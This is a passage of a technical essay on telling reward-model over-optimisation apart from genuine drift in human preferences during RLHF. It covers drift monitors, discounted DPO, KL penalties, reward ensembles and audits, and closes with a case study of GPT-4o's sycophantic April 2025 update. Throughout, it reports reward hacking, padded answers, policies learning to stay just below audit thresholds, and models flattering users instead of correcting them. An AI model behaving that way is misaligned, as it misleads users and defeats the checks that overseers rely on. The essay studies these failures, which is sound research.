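With β = 1, the monitor could still detect a change in preferences. At β = 0.5, the target score is already falling and the windows can't be compared, so the monitor would stop providing information about preferences at roughly the point where developers most need to know why ratings are falling.

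The discriminators in this example receive only the type of each answer as input. With the full text, they could find many more differences. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to distinguish the outputs of a Qwen base model from those of its instruction-tuned version, and it was right 96.8% of the time. Two checkpoints from one run of preference training would probably differ less. But training seems to cause the difference, because the classifier was at most 59.6% accurate (chance is 50%) when one model produced all the text using two different sampling methods.

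Ackermann and colleagues had a related problem when they reweighted old comparisons, because the weights can vary so much that a few comparisons dominate the result. In their language model experiments, they therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. This makes training more stable but removes most of the correction.

Re-rating earlier outputs can show which kind of change occurred because raters in both periods then judge the same outputs, whereas with more labels of the same kind they would still be judging different ones.

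### Full text or a few features

Discriminators can also separate the windows by features that raters don't care about. Sun and colleagues found that their classifier remained almost as accurate after they shuffled the words of each response, which means much of the difference between models lies in word choice. If the assistant starts opening its answers with a new stock phrase, the monitor may flag the windows as incomparable even though raters ignore the phrase.

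Developers could instead describe each output by a few features, such as length and tone. Cai and colleagues' method can compare such summaries of the inputs. This improves the overlap, but a change in any feature the summary leaves out can then look like a change in preferences.

Suppose the summary records only length, and long answers contained detail in spring but contain padding by autumn. Raters now choose long answers less often than they chose answers of the same length in spring. Their preferences are the same and the cause is over-optimisation, but the monitor classifies the change as real drift. A monitor with too few features may make this mistake, and one with the full text may be unable to determine whether preferences changed.

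Some assumption about which outputs are similar is unavoidable. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves this for continuous inputs. A test that wrongly reports a change in $p(y \mid x)$ at most 5% of the time, whatever the data, also detects a real change at most 5% of the time. A useful test needs further assumptions, such as labels varying smoothly with the inputs. Text isn't continuous, but the same pair of outputs rarely occurs twice by chance, so comparing two periods requires assuming that raters treat similar pairs similarly.

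Oda's method builds that assumption into the discriminators. The companion paper shows that a poor first discriminator can inflate the estimate of $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ and a poor second one can lower it, each by no more than its own avoidable loss. In a deliberately difficult example, a first discriminator that was too simple produced a false signal of 0.024 when the labelling had not changed. A more flexible one removed the false signal. But 0.024 is larger than the 0.014 produced by the real preference change in the example above, so developers would need to check the monitor on data where they know nothing has changed.

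### Late labels and mixed causes

The monitor needed 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change. A team that collects 200 comparisons a week would wait two and a half to eight weeks, and probably longer if its labels are noisier than the benchmark's. Late labels add to the delay. In Oda's test, the monitor detected real drift after 1,300 cases when labels arrived immediately, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. Late labels did not delay the detection of virtual drift, because $I(Z;X)$ does not require labels.

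Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, try to rely less on labels. Their system estimates the probability of each type of drift from changes in the inputs, in the model's confidence, and in how well that confidence matches the model's accuracy. It also requests labels for a small random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate.

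This would help only a little with preference change. The first two signals would be unaffected if raters changed their minds about the same outputs, and the third requires labels. Developers could learn from the limit on the error rate that the reward model had become unreliable, but not why.

Both causes can also occur together. Oda's monitor reports real drift whenever $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ passes its threshold, even if the inputs have also changed a lot. If the assistant is padding its answers and raters are also tiring of long ones, the monitor would report only the change in the raters. Developers should therefore check both $I(Z;X)$ and $I(Z;Y \mid X)$. On INSECTS, a real dataset with five known change points, every change involved both kinds of drift, with $I(Z;X)$ between 0.26 and 0.31 and $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ between 0.13 and 0.24.

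### Changes in who is rating

Preference labels can show real drift even if nobody has changed their mind. The monitor would also correctly detect drift if experts with different tastes had gradually replaced beginners. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such unrecorded differences hidden context, and proves that ordinary preference learning merges them into a single set of scores without any sign that it has done so.

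The same person may also choose differently in different states. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that such effects act like noise if they are independent and average out around a stable preference. They may not average out if raters' states shift persistently, such as when a new schedule leaves everyone more tired. The monitor could then report real drift even though the raters' considered preferences had not changed.

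If developers record who gave each label, they can include the rater's identity or experience in $X$, so that the monitor compares beginners with beginners and experts with experts. This works only if both windows include both groups. If the company has replaced all its raters, the windows again can't be compared.

The companion paper includes two tests of changes in labelling. In the first, Oda simulated a change in guidelines by swapping two easily confused labels in part of a forest-type dataset, affecting 22% of the cases. The inputs were unchanged, so a monitor that used only inputs could not have detected the swap, but $I(Z;Y \mid X)$ was nine standard errors above zero.

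The second test used CIFAR-10H, a collection of people's labels for small images. The method detected a change when Oda randomly corrupted 10% of the labels. It detected no difference between real groups of annotators, such as fast and slow ones or more and less accurate ones; all the differences were below 0.001. Oda treats this as a limit on the method's sensitivity, not as evidence that the groups label alike. People mostly agree about what is in a picture, so there may have been little to find, and groups with different tastes in chatbot answers could differ more. Still, only this test involved naturally occurring differences between people, and the method did not detect them.

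## Why do the remedies differ?

Developers who see ratings fall will usually retrain the model, and they must first decide what to do with their existing labels. Suppose the developers of the long-winded assistant have two years of comparisons in which the longer answer usually won. If raters have since tired of long answers, those labels are now misleading, and a reward model fitted to them will keep favouring length. If raters' preferences haven't changed, the labels are still correct, and discarding them would leave a less accurate reward model that the assistant could exploit more easily.

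### Giving old labels less weight

Developers can also keep old labels but count them for less. Son and colleagues do this in Non-Stationary DPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary DPO adds up a loss $\ell_i$ for every comparison $i$. The new version multiplies each loss by a weight that shrinks with the label's age:

$$\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ell_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the time step at which a rater made the comparison, $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Labels from the latest step have a weight of 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label loses half its weight in 13 or 14 steps and has less than 1% of it left after 99. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

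Suppose the assistant's developers collected the same number of comparisons every week for 100 weeks. The longer answer won 70% of the time in the first 70 weeks and 40% in the last 30. With equal weights, the longer answer appears to win 61% of the time, so training would favour longer answers even though they now lose most comparisons. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the last 30 weeks have 79% of the total weight and the estimate is 46%. That is still 6 points too high, but it is below 50%, so training would favour shorter answers.

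Son and colleagues derive a value for $\gamma$ from how much preferences change in total, which developers would rarely know. The exact value mattered little in their small artificial test, where accuracy stayed above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. They also prove an upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times under the usual guarantees for a fixed target.

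They then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on three datasets with simulated drift, each spread over 100 time steps. In one, the preferred answers to questions about global issues shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Ordinary DPO predicted the final preferences about 55% of the time and the discounted version more than 60%. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the change for itself, hardly helped.

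In the other two datasets, the labels switched from one reward model to another at a certain step. Discounting helped most when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, with a gap of up to about 20 percentage points. When the change was gradual, the gap was still over 10 points.

These simulated changes are much larger than anything researchers have measured in raters. On one dataset, discounting did no better than ordinary DPO when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of the training pairs or fewer. On another, the researchers set $\gamma$ using the known date of the change, which gave their method information a developer would not have. The language model tests measured only how well each model predicted preferences on held-out pairs, not whether people preferred its outputs.

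### Keeping old labels when the target is fixed

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated relabelling and retraining with a fixed target. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a frozen gold reward model in place of raters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

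They compared three ways of choosing the proxy's training data: only the latest round's labels, all the labels so far, or a sample drawn from all rounds that was no larger in total than one round's data. Keeping all the labels gave the best gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL divergence with all three methods.

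Much of the advantage of keeping all the labels probably came from having more of them: 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. The fixed-size sample is a fairer test of whether a label's age matters. It did slightly better than the latest labels alone, so with a fixed target an old label was about as useful as a new one. If the gold model's preferences had reversed after the second round, half of the 4,000 labels would have been wrong.

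Retraining only partly removed over-optimisation. The gains shrank after three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and gold scores remained after four.

The policy's starting point also mattered, and the most reliable choice was to return in every round to the original model, from before any preference training. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after so much training. Blending the policy's weights with earlier ones helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs. A policy that has already over-optimised may therefore stay that way even after better labels repair the reward model.

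### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose developers discount their old labels when preferences have not changed. Unequal weights make a dataset less informative, and a standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of label $i$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 time steps that have equal numbers of labels, the weights for the steps add up to 19.9 and their squares to 10.3. The effective sample is about 39 steps, so standard errors rise by a factor of $\sqrt{100/39}$, or about 1.6.

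The loss of precision may not matter for common features of the outputs. If the longer answer wins 70% of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of that share rises from 1.4 to 2.3 points. But if only 50 of the comparisons involve a rarer feature, the standard error for that feature rises from 6.5 to 10.4 points. Optimisation can also turn errors about rare features into common faults.

However, Son and colleagues found that discounting matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift. This is encouraging, but with only 500 pairs, the test could have missed an accuracy loss of one or two percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary pairs also poorly predicts what happens under heavy optimisation, as in the earlier example of padded answers.

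Stronger discounting of old labels makes estimates noisier. In the experiments where Son and colleagues knew the date of the change, they chose $\gamma$ so that labels from before it had less than 1% of full weight. For a change at step 81, that means $\gamma \approx 0.76$ and an effective sample of about 7 steps out of 100. If the target had not actually changed, this discounting would make standard errors 3.7 times as large as equal weighting would, with no benefit.

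The number of labels matters too. Son and colleagues trained on 10,000 or more comparisons, and the benefit of extra labels shrinks quickly. Discounting 4,000 comparisons with $\gamma = 0.95$ over 100 steps would leave the equivalent of about 1,500, and Gao and colleagues' proxies needed more than that to do much better than chance. Mild discounting is therefore a reasonable precaution for a company with plenty of labels, but a company with only a few thousand has more reason to check first whether preferences have changed.

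### Forgetting only what changed

Discounting by age also treats every preference as equally likely to be out of date. Someone who used to like long answers and now likes short ones probably still wants them to be accurate. If developers discount all the old labels, they lose evidence about accuracy as well as about length.

*PEARL* proposes a more selective method for systems that choose which of several language models' answers to show each user. The system predicts how the user will rate each answer and tracks how uncertain it is about different combinations of features. Normally, this uncertainty only falls as ratings accumulate. Under this method, an unusually large prediction error raises it again, but only for the combination of features involved. The system then tries a wider range of answers of that kind without changing its other predictions.

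In simulations where PRISM participants' preferences reversed, this method scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forgot everything at the same rate. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as picking the answer with the highest predicted rating. A model that never updated after the reversals earned an average reward of 0.480, lower than the 0.537 from choosing answers at random.

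The method responds to prediction errors, whatever their cause. A large error could mean that the user has changed or that the model was always wrong about such answers, and collecting more ratings makes sense either way. But the method needs steady ratings from the same users, and the tests involved selecting among existing answers, not training a language model. Developers who train on comparisons could apply the same idea by hand. If re-rating shows that only preferences about length have changed, they can discount the comparisons that probably depended on length and keep the others.

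### Staying close to the old policy

With a flawed proxy, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model whose outputs the proxy scores fairly accurately, although this protection can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. When preferences have changed, the policy needs to change too, but the penalty keeps it close to its old behaviour.

Suppose preference training in the spring left the assistant writing long answers 95% of the time and short ones 5%. Raters now prefer the short answer in 73% of comparisons, which is a score gap of 1. The developers fit a perfectly accurate reward model to the new labels and retrain with the spring policy as the reference. The best policy's odds of writing a short answer are the old odds multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. The table compares the result with the target scores from the earlier example, in which the reward model overrated padded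 answers:

| Penalty weight β | Short answers after preferences changed | Target score with a flawed proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 74% | −0.43 |

The penalty that works best against the flawed proxy leaves the assistant writing long answers 87% of the time, even though most raters now dislike them. Short answers become the majority only when β is below about 0.34. A β that low is safe here because the new reward model is accurate, but a real reward model would have its own errors.

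Developers can ease this conflict by restarting from the model they had before any preference training and using it as the reference. The penalty then no longer keeps the model close to the spring raters' preferences. Restarting was also the most reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' fixed-target experiments, so it is a sensible default when the cause is unknown. However, it means repeating the training, and the original model's behavior may also be outdated if it was trained on old demonstrations.

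Methods for updating a model repeatedly often try to satisfy current preferences while keeping the model close to its earlier policies, according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). This is meant to prevent the model from losing good behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, each time it learns something new. Chen, Sun and colleagues note that most of these methods deal with forgetting and few with conflict, where a new preference contradicts an old one. They describe how much new preferences should override old ones as a central unsolved problem.

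Some evidence suggests that the penalty works as intended. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models with an ordinary KL penalty against proxies fitted to a gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, although 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. After its peak, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations when the penalty was a fifth of the ordinary strength, and by at most 0.007 when it was twice or ten times the ordinary strength. They credit the penalty for the plateau, but each of these other strengths had little replication, and even the largest fall was small.

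Early stopping has a similar effect to the penalty. Going back to an earlier checkpoint can undo over-optimisation, but it may also raise ratings if raters have tired of long answers, because it had less training towards length. That checkpoint still hasn't learned what raters want now. Higher ratings after a rollback therefore don't prove over-optimisation, and developers who assume they do may retrain with the same outdated labels.

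### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They then optimised against the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

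$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j \;-\; \lambda \operatorname{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k),$$

where $r_j$ is the score from model $j$, $k$ is the number of models and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five models score a detailed answer and a padded one, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
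| Padded, one model scores it correctly | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Padded, all five overrate it | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A single accurate model is enough for the two cautious methods to reject the padded answer, while the plain average rates the two answers equally. If all five models make the same mistake, none of the methods helps.

Coste and colleagues made a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n sampling, the cautious methods showed no over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, they needed a small KL penalty to prevent it, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. An ensemble allows a weaker penalty, which can make it easier for a policy to follow new preferences if the reward models learn those preferences from new labels.

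The shared mistakes in the last row of the table are common in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain how shared errors limit the benefit. If every pair of models has errors with correlation $\rho$ and each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $J$ models has an error variance of

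$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If five models each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average has error variance $0.6\sigma^2$, about the same as the average of 1.7 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring the variance below $0.5\sigma^2$.

They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error common to all the models. Each score is the target score plus that model's error. If the target score for some outputs falls by two points and every model's error rises by two, the scores and the disagreement between them stay the same. Developers need outside evidence of quality to detect the change.

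Afrin and Shihab's argument also applies to changing preferences, though they do not discuss them. When raters come to like long answers less, every reward model fitted to the spring labels acquires the same new error. The models agree as closely as before, so the ensemble does not reveal the error, and penalizing disagreement has no effect on the outdated preference.

Penalties based on other measures of uncertainty have the same weakness. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces the reward when value estimates disagree with one another or when annotators do. Singha explicitly assumes that the reward is likely to be more wrong where uncertainty is higher. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used small simulated tasks and artificial annotators, so they are weak evidence about language models.

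A penalty based on disagreement between annotators could even be harmful when preferences change. If developers pool spring and autumn labels, the labels will conflict most on the features that raters have changed their minds about. The penalty would then treat a clear new preference as unreliable and weaken the training signal where the assistant most needs to change.

### Fresh labels and new instructions

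New labels help in both cases, but developers should collect them on different outputs. If the proxy is flawed and the target is fixed, raters have never judged the kind of answer the assistant now writes, so developers should label those answers and add the results to the old data. If preferences have changed, the old labels are wrong even for outputs the assistant has always produced, so developers need current judgements of those as well.

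Developers can also use new judgements directly in training. In some of their training runs, Wang and colleagues audited a random share of the outputs. Each audited output received the gold score instead of the proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by too much. Raising the share from 2% to 20%, while reducing the penalty to keep its expected value the same, increased the win rate by about 4 points according to separate judge models. Auditing suspicious outputs was no more efficient than auditing random ones, and there were early signs that policies learned to stay just below the threshold for an audit. If preferences might have changed, audits should use current raters, because a frozen gold model would still score outputs by the old preferences.

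If raters miss errors, more labels from the same raters won't help. They need more time, the source texts or tools for checking. If people have only become stricter about everything, the model doesn't need new labels or retraining.

New instructions to raters are useful when the labels reward something the developers do not want. For example, telling ChatGPT's early trainers to ignore length might have reduced the part of its verbosity that came from their labels. But if raters already dislike padding and have never been shown any, the instructions were fine, and the data lacks comparisons with padded answers. If raters' preferences have changed, telling them to judge as they did last year would only hide the change.

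Changing the instructions also creates a break in the data, because labels from before and after the change follow different rules, as if preferences had changed overnight. Since the developers know when the change happened and which rule it affected, they don't need to gradually reduce the weight of all their old labels. They can relabel or drop the old comparisons that the rule affects and keep the others at full weight.

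### Retraining on preferences the model has shaped

Collecting fresh labels after each round of training creates a feedback loop, because the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this loop can make errors worse. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, ignoring the policy's influence on it. The policy then moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those outputs can reinforce the errors. In their small-scale tests, this reinforcement was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the target.

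Their remedy adjusts the reward for each output by an estimate of how retraining on it would change its score. If retraining would lower the score, the output is probably overrated and gets less reward now. They tested this on a small Llama model and had another model judge its answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, a version with adjustments calculated from the true preferences beat ordinary repeated training in 63% of comparisons. A practical version, which used only the changes in scores between successive reward models, won 55%.

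Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduced over-optimisation, so the loop is not always harmful. Unlike this one, their most successful setup kept all the earlier labels and restarted the policy in every round, which may have prevented errors from building up. They also point out that repeated retraining is not guaranteed to settle down, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy trained on it.

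In both sets of experiments, a frozen model supplied the preferences, so the policy could influence only the reward model. When the raters use the assistant themselves, it can influence their preferences too. Suppose users prefer answers of 200 words, but a bias in the reward model makes the assistant write answers 20% longer than users want. Between rounds, users' preferred length moves halfway towards the length they have been reading, so after the first round they prefer 220 words. The developers collect fresh labels and retrain, but the same bias pushes the assistant to 264 words, and users come to prefer 242. After four rounds they prefer 293 words, and the assistant's next version will write about 351.

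In every round, the assistant's answers are only 20% longer than its users currently prefer. The developers might conclude that the situation is stable, although the fresh labels keep rewarding the assistant for the change it caused in those preferences. If the users' preferences had not changed, or if the developers had kept using the original labels, the answers would have stayed at 240 words.

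Discounting makes this problem worse because it gives the most weight to the preferences the assistant has influenced most. Son and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats present preferences as the ones that matter. Labels from before people used the assistant, or from people who have never used it, are more useful. But relying on them permanently could hold users to preferences they have good reasons to abandon. The eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare differ on whose preferences should count, and more data will not settle that question. Developers therefore have to decide which influences they consider legitimate before deciding which labels to keep.

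### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | What to do | Harm if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation against a fixed proxy | Keep the old labels and add labels for new outputs. Stop earlier, strengthen the KL penalty or use an ensemble. Restart a badly damaged policy. | If preferences have changed, old labels outweigh new ones and the model keeps its outdated behaviour. |
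| Preferences changed for outside reasons | Discount or replace the labels that the change affects. Collect current judgements of old and new outputs. Do not use the old policy as the reference. | If the target is stable, the reward model has fewer effective labels and is easier to exploit. |
| The assistant changed its users' preferences | Decide whose preferences should count. Collect labels from people who have not used it, and keep labels from before the influence. | If people changed for their own reasons, the model holds them to preferences they have left behind. |
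| Raters miss errors | Give raters more time, sources and tools, or add expert checks. | If the disagreement is about taste, experts' tastes replace those of users. |
| Labels reward something the developers do not want | Change the instructions and relabel the comparisons they affect. | If raters' preferences have changed, the instructions hide it. |
| Raters became stricter about everything | Leave the policy alone and adjust how to read the ratings. | If the outputs have become worse, a real decline continues. |

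## What caused the sycophancy in GPT-4o's April 2025 update?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, so outsiders can compare the possible causes with a record of real training.

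### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, some for whether answers are correct or safe and others for whether users like them. The weighted combination of these signals is the proxy.

In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

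An invented example shows how two changes can be fairly harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal, but the flattering one wins by 2 points on thumbs. The starting model writes both equally often, and the KL penalty has a weight of β = 0.1:

| Reward | Primary weight | Thumbs weight | Flattering answer's lead | Flattering answers after training |
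|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.005% |
| Thumbs added | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 12% |
| Primary signal weakened | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.09% |
| Both changes | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 73% |

### What the tests showed

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. According to four employees, these users were also more likely to come back every day (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

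Expert testers were less happy, and some felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good A/B results.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training a model to get thumbs-up should improve those ratings whether or not its answers get better.

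The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model gave absurd praise. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that all users had the older model by late Tuesday.

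### The case for a changed proxy

The evidence best supports the explanation that OpenAI changed the proxy. The company says it added a signal and that the balance between signals shifted, and the model's behaviour changed in the direction one would expect the new signal to favour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

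An experiment at Meta shows that a change of this kind can have such effects. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can add to a Meta AI answer. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on this reward, and randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts per version:

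| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The answers became more cheerful, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. The weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54%, much as OpenAI describes its primary signal losing influence.

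The three groups used the models at the same time, so a change in preferences can't explain the differences between them. The reward model also predicted correctly that hearts would increase. Checking it against new reactions would have revealed no fault, because the problem was the choice of signal. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and those came mostly from particular kinds of conversation. Thumbs ratings may be similarly unrepresentative, since people choose when to give them. However, Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so their experiment supports the general mechanism more than it supports this explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

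### Memory and training data

The other changes in the April update could also have contributed. OpenAI says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Later work gives more reason to suspect memory. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages that invited them to agree with doubtful claims. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Including earlier conversation also raised the rate, even when that conversation came from a different user.

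The fresher data is harder to assess because OpenAI has not described it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. Models that had learned only from example answers already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

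These results are a good reason not to blame user feedback for sycophancy in general. They are less informative about why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the previous one. Base models may also differ between companies. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's.

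### Could harder optimisation have contributed?

A fixed proxy can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI changed the reward. But the model then trained against the new reward, and longer training could have made the flattery worse. OpenAI's accounts do not include the length of training, the KL divergence or the behaviour of intermediate checkpoints, so over-optimisation remains possible.

There are also signs that the problem started earlier. Shortly before the rollback began, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the version from late March. If thumbs feedback entered the reward only in April, it can't explain sycophancy in March, though over-optimisation against the older reward could. It is not entirely clear when thumbs feedback entered the reward, because OpenAI's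 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, describes it as a regular part of how the company teaches its models.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. In its experiments, this tilt in the reward predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. OpenAI could measure the tilt of its March and April rewards on the same saved answers. If the March reward already favoured sycophantic answers, optimisation against it probably contributed to the problem. If only the April reward did, the new signal is the more likely cause.

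### Did users change their minds?

There is little sign that users' preferences changed. The people in the A/B test liked the new version, and complaints began as soon as everyone had it, which left little time for tastes to shift. The people who complained were also mostly not the people in the test. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if only one in a thousand disliked the update enough to complain, that would be 500,000 people, but a share that small would barely change the A/B average.

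Some users may have liked the praise at first and quickly tired of it, as people gradually did with the relationship-seeking chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trials. Others may have learned that the praise was worth less than they had thought, for example by seeing the same chatbot tell someone else that a "soggy cereal cafe" has potential. If they then gave lower ratings to compliments on their own business ideas, they would be using new information about what the compliments were worth, while still having the same preference for honest praise.

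The one longer-term change OpenAI describes is that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This is a change in prompts, and it could make flattery more harmful even if people liked flattery only as much as before.

### Approval and reflection

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. This is compatible with the proxy having changed, and would explain why the change did harm, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings record what people approve of in the moment, which may differ from what they want on reflection.

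Other evidence shows that people often approve of flattery. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 models sided with people in personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced they were right.

The size of this preference depends on who is judging and how. Across three sets of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable answer only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. When users made unjustified moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena voters and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to study diverse values. Arena voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, as are people who give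 a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so thumbs ratings plausibly reward flattery more than trained raters do.

None of this shows that the people who liked the April version would have rejected it later, because the approval and the complaints came from different groups. Asking the people who approved again might not settle the question either, since people persuaded by flattery may still be glad of it. As with raters who miss errors, it would help to have judges who know the facts and were not flattered themselves.

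### What would have decided between them

The most useful missing evidence is a set of training runs that each leave out one of the April changes. OpenAI had tested the changes individually, but the harm may have come from their combination, and these runs would show whether removing any one of them makes the flattery go away. Checkpoints saved during the runs would show whether the flattery also grew with more training.

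OpenAI could also have used the crossed design by asking the same people to judge saved answers from the March and April versions before release and again some weeks later. If they preferred the April answers at first and the March answers later, they had changed their minds, and interviews or factual checks could help show whether they had new tastes or new information. Thumbs-up rates by the number of days each person had used the update would be an easier clue to get. A rate that started high and fell would suggest that people tired of the praise, while a steady rate would suggest that the complaints came from a minority who had disliked it from the beginning.

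### Why withdrawing the update was only a partial remedy

Restoring an old version is a sensible response to a bad change in the proxy, because the old policy never trained on the new reward. It also works for over-optimisation if the old version dates from before the damage. Developers don't need to know which change was responsible, but a successful rollback doesn't show which one it was if it removes every change in the model at once, as OpenAI's did.

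If users' preferences had changed, OpenAI would have had no particular reason to expect the March version to suit them better, since it was trained on even older feedback. If users had instead approved of responses they would not endorse on reflection, the rollback would remove the worst flattery but leave in place the A/B test that had favoured it, and the next sycophantic update could pass the same test. The March version was itself sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose it over an older one to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

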